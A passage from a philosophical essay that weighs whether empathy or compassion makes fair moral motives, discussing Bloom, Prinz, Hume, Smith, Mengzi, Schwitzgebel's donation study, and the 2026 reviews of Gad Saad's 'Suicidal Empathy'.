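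His examples of stronger motives are guilt, happiness and anger. People who had given electric shocks to an innocent person later made more than three times as many fundraising calls for a charity as people who had not. In another experiment, 87.5% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a passer-by pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't, though later attempts failed to reproduce this result. People also pay to punish cheats when they are angry.

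These findings concern the strength of the motives, but the argument needs the motives to be fair. The guilty callers worked for whichever charity asked, not for the person they had hurt. Prinz himself cites a study in which people who watched a film that made them angry recommended harsher punishments in unrelated cases. Bloom notes that lynch mobs in the American South were often angry on behalf of white women in stories about rape. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that listing empathy's biases achieves nothing unless someone can name an equally strong, less biased motive.

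Bloom proposes compassion, guided by reasoning, in place of empathy. He learned of the evidence for it from Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk who has worked with the neuroscientist Tania Singer. In their research, sharing other people's suffering wore people out, while compassion energised them and led them to help more. Similarly, when Bloom's uncle was treated for cancer, he liked the doctors who were calm, clear and respectful, not those who mirrored his anxiety.

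This is good evidence that compassion lasts longer, but a compassionate nurse may still favour patients who remind her of her sister. The evidence on fairness is worse for Bloom. Batson made people feel concern for Sheri, which Bloom calls compassion, and this led them to move her ahead of children with stronger claims. The Americans who offered less money to Russian children than to American ones also reported less compassion for the Russian children.

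Bloom's own experiment on retaliation has the same problem. He and Nick Stagnaro told people about an imaginary atrocity abroad, such as the kidnapping and torture of journalists, and asked how the American government should respond. People who scored higher on a standard empathy questionnaire wanted harsher action. The researchers did not try to increase anyone's empathy, and such questionnaires usually also ask about concern for others, so compassion may have driven the wish to retaliate as much as affective sharing did.

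Bloom would reply that compassion, unlike empathy, doesn't need a particular person as its object. People can care about victims of climate change who have not been born. He adds that institutions correct bias better than good intentions do, and points to orchestras that have musicians audition behind a screen. If Joan were running the hardship fund for her firm's thirty dismissed workers, she could have someone remove the names from the applications and ask everyone the same questions. This would work whichever emotion made her want to help, but it would not help her decide how to spend her own evenings.

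Some of Bloom's critics think that compassion depends on empathy, so people who suppressed their empathy would lose their compassion too. A psychiatrist in his audience told him that in fifty years of practice, empathy had been what led to compassion. Masterson (2020), in *Against Bloom*, argues that conscience cannot grow without empathy, and asks why reason could not guide empathy as well as it guides compassion. Bloom answers that children aged one to three show plenty of kindness and concern, while affective sharing comes later and less reliably. Prinz similarly notes that children can tell moral rules from conventions before they are three, but do not use empathy much in moral reasoning until high school. This is evidence against the claim that conscience begins with empathy. Empathy could still improve an adult's conscience, and whether reason could guide empathy is a separate question.

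### Correcting empathy by reflection

Hume and Smith knew that sympathy is uneven, and both thought that people could correct for it. Hume observed in the *Treatise* that we sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers and more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we approve of the same virtues in China as in England. A master may feel more affection for a faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, but he doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man. Hume thought that people adopt "some steady and general points of view" because they would never agree about anyone if each judged only from his own position. From these points of view, they consider how a man's character affects the people around him.

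Hume admitted that feelings often don't follow this correction. A master may sincerely call Brutus a better man than his servant and still be fonder of the servant. The general point of view therefore improves what people say about one another more than it changes whom they want to help. Joan already knows that Maria needs her more, and the general point of view would let her admit it.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith imagines that an earthquake has swallowed up the empire of China. A humane European would express his sorrow, reflect on the uncertainty of life, and then go about his business. If he were to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight. But he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million Chinese lives to save the finger. His feelings for the Chinese can't be what stops him, since they are weaker than his feelings about the finger.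 Smith's answer is "reason, principle, conscience", which he also describes as an impartial spectator within the man, who reminds him that he is only one of many and no better than anyone else.

Smith thought it absurd to expect great sympathy for misfortunes we know nothing about, and he did not conclude that the man ought to grieve for China as he would for his finger. He saw no fault in unequal feeling, only in sacrificing others to it. By this standard, Joan can be fonder of Peter, but it would be wrong for her to give him Maria's share of the hardship fund.

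People on both sides of the modern dispute claim Smith as an ally. Bloom often draws on him, according to the Claremont Review of Books, while Public Seminar (2025) counts him among the greatest champions of what we now call empathy. The China passage supports Bloom, because in it conscience restrains selfishness where feeling could not. But Smith's spectator judges by entering into other people's situations, and Masterson points out that Smith, unlike Bloom, never separated the thinking part of sympathy from the feeling part.

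Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reply to Prinz and Bloom in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (2018). They concede that empathy spontaneously favours people close to us and cannot take in large numbers. But they argue that empathising involves imagining what others feel, which people can do deliberately as well as automatically. People can therefore reflect on who deserves their concern, choose to imagine what those others feel, and come to care about them as a result.

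In the vaccine example, reflective empathy would mean that an official who has met the dead girl's parents also imagines a mother whose child would have died without the vaccine. He would then have one family in mind on each side, and would still have to count to learn that there are 36 on one side and one on the other. Reflection therefore corrects his empathy only partly, which is all that Persson and Savulescu claim it can do. Imagining the second mother does give the larger number some of the emotional pull that the girl's story already has, which is the use Steinberg found for empathy. Bloom would say that a compassionate official needs only the number. Experiments would be needed to find out whether imagining the mother makes officials choose better, since the evidence on motivated empathy shows only that people sometimes choose where to direct their feelings.

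### Extending care from near to far

Hume and Smith correct partial feelings by stepping back from them, whereas Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, builds on them. Schwitzgebel, who discusses Mengzi while criticising the idea of imagining oneself in other people's shoes, starts with Mengzi's example of a child about to fall into a well. Mengzi thinks anyone who suddenly saw this would feel alarm and compassion, and not in order to impress the parents or win praise from the neighbours. He calls this feeling the "sprout" of benevolence, which people have to cultivate.

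King Xuan of Qi, a brutal ruler whom Mengzi advised, once saw an ox being led to ritual slaughter. He could not bear its frightened look, so he had a sheep killed instead. His subjects thought he was being stingy. His choice fits the pattern Bloom describes, since he pitied the animal in front of him and sacrificed one he couldn't see. Mengzi more hopefully concluded that if the king could pity an ox, he could also care for his people, and that he needed to extend to them the kindness he already felt.

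Schwitzgebel contrasts the Golden Rule with Mengzi's approach. Someone who follows the Golden Rule asks what she would want in another person's place and does that for them. Someone who follows Mengzi starts with a person she already cares about, notices that a more distant person is similar in the ways that matter, and wants the same things for them. Schwitzgebel finds Mengzi's approach more appealing because it does not base concern for others on concern for oneself. The same reasoning can also extend concern from others to oneself. A woman who would object if her sister's husband insulted her sister in public may realise that she shouldn't accept such insults herself.

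Reasoning from likeness makes people kinder only if they keep the feeling they began with. Bryan Van Norden notes that someone who only wants to be consistent could become so by caring less about those nearby. King Xuan, for example, could have had the ox killed too.

Schwitzgebel and his colleagues had online participants read one of 90 short arguments for giving to charity, or a neutral text, and then let them donate up to $10 of a surprise bonus. Participants donated an average of $3.86 after reading one of the six arguments that a coder classed as Mengzian, and $3.38 after reading one of the others. The coder classified the arguments only after the experiment was over, so this result needs repeating. Eight arguments used perspective taking or similar thought experiments, and their readers donated $3.29 on average, compared with $3.43 for the rest, a difference that could be chance. The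 arguments came from a contest whose rules told writers to avoid emotion and not to mention individuals, which excluded the vivid imagining that Persson and Savulescu recommend.

According to the winning argument in the first round of the study, $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind. Most readers would pay $25,000, if they could, to save their own child's sight, so they should give the $25 unless a poor child's suffering matters less than a thousandth as much. The argument doesn't require equal concern, so it also works for Confucians, who accept "graded love" that is stronger for family than for strangers. Similarly, if Maria's loss is three times as great as Peter's, and Joan gives Maria only half as much weight, she should still help Maria first.

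### Suicidal empathy

In May 2026 Gad Saad, a Canadian marketing professor with a background in evolutionary psychology, published *Suicidal Empathy*. It became a bestseller with the help of Elon Musk, who had called empathy the fundamental weakness of Western civilisation. Saad himself calls empathy "a noble and evolutionarily selected virtue" (quoted in d'Ancona, *Unempathetic man*), but he complains that guilt and the wish to look good lead people in the West to feel it for the wrong people, such as violent criminals and illegal migrants, at the expense of their own societies. One of his cases is a Norwegian man who felt guilty when the authorities deported the Somali immigrant who had raped him.

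Reviews of Saad's book divided roughly along political lines. The Spectator's *The benevolence trap* called it smart and "immensely pertinent". Ben Sixsmith, a conservative critic, agreed with part of the thesis in Quillette's *Playing Gad* (2026) but found the book rambling and nearly unreadable. Pope (2026), in *What ‘Suicidal Empathy’ gets wrong about the human person*, objected to its moral standards for allocating resources. The Bulwark's reviewer, in *The Smugness of Anti-Empathy Politics*, agreed that empathy taken too far can do damage, but thought Saad blamed it for policies that people support for quite different reasons.

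Saad and Bloom both think that empathy misleads people about policy, but Saad complains that it favours outsiders, while Bloom complains that it favours insiders. One of Bloom's examples is Ann Coulter's book against immigration, which he says uses stories of raped children to turn readers against immigrants. Some readers nevertheless treat Saad and Bloom as allies. Signs of the Times' *Is Empathy Killing the West* (2025) groups Bloom with Christian conservatives who think the West will undo itself through empathy.

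They also disagree about what fair treatment would be. In the National Post's *'The West is really a miracle'* (2026), Saad asks whether the West still believes it has a right to put its own citizens first. Vice President J.D. Vance, whom The Washington Times (2026) lists with Saad among critics of misplaced empathy, has defended the Christian idea that love should go first to those closest to us. If governments owe their citizens more, giving migrants equal weight is too much. Otherwise, Saad would have to show that migrants get more than equal weight.

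The most convincing part of Saad's case concerns false beliefs, and Sixsmith puts it better than Saad does. Sixsmith imagines Jane, who takes in a homeless man called James. When James starts to abuse her, she reasons that she would never behave like that unless something terrible had happened to her, so something terrible must have happened to him. Sixsmith thinks it more likely that James is less conscientious than she is. Jane is projecting, and experiments have repeatedly shown that people do this. Her error about James is systematic, and she could correct it by learning how people like him usually behave.

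The broader claim, that Western policy gives outsiders too much concern, needs a different kind of evidence. Experiments on group bias mostly find that people feel more for their own group or less for its rivals, which supports Bloom. Saad could answer that the activists and officials he has in mind are not typical of the participants. To test this, researchers would have to ask these activists and officials to choose between equally needy insiders and outsiders.

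They would also have to ask whom these people regard as insiders. Daniel Ross Goodman, who praised the book in the Washington Examiner's *Gad Saad, the doctor who diagnosed the West* (2026), complains that progressives who marched for black victims were silent when Jews were attacked. If that is accurate, those progressives may have been loyal to a political coalition that included black people but not Jews. They would then be showing the favouritism for insiders that Bloom describes, but their insiders would include a group that Saad counts as outsiders.

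A single case can't show that empathy caused a decision. In New York in 2026, the police accused a man of pushing a retired teacher down a flight of subway stairs to her death. A young woman he had allegedly attacked weeks earlier had declined to help prosecute him. She told the *New York Post* that "maybe a part of me" hadn't wanted to put another black man in jail. Saad's supporters blamed misplaced empathy. The Bulwark's reviewer, who read the whole interview, suspected that she had wanted to avoid the trouble of a trial.

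Collecting such cases also relies on the reaction Bloom distrusts, because readers feel for a single victim and draw a conclusion about a policy. Bloom advises anyone who hears a politician do this to ask for the numbers. For a policy on releasing prisoners, that means counting the crimes released prisoners commit and the crimes the policy prevents. If Bloom is right about the analyses in Massachusetts, the outrage over Horton ended a programme that was making people safer. Counting could also show that Saad is right about some policies. The Bulwark's reviewer, who disliked almost everything about Saad's book, accepts that refusing on compassionate grounds to hospitalise people in an acute mental health crisis can do grave harm, including to the patients.
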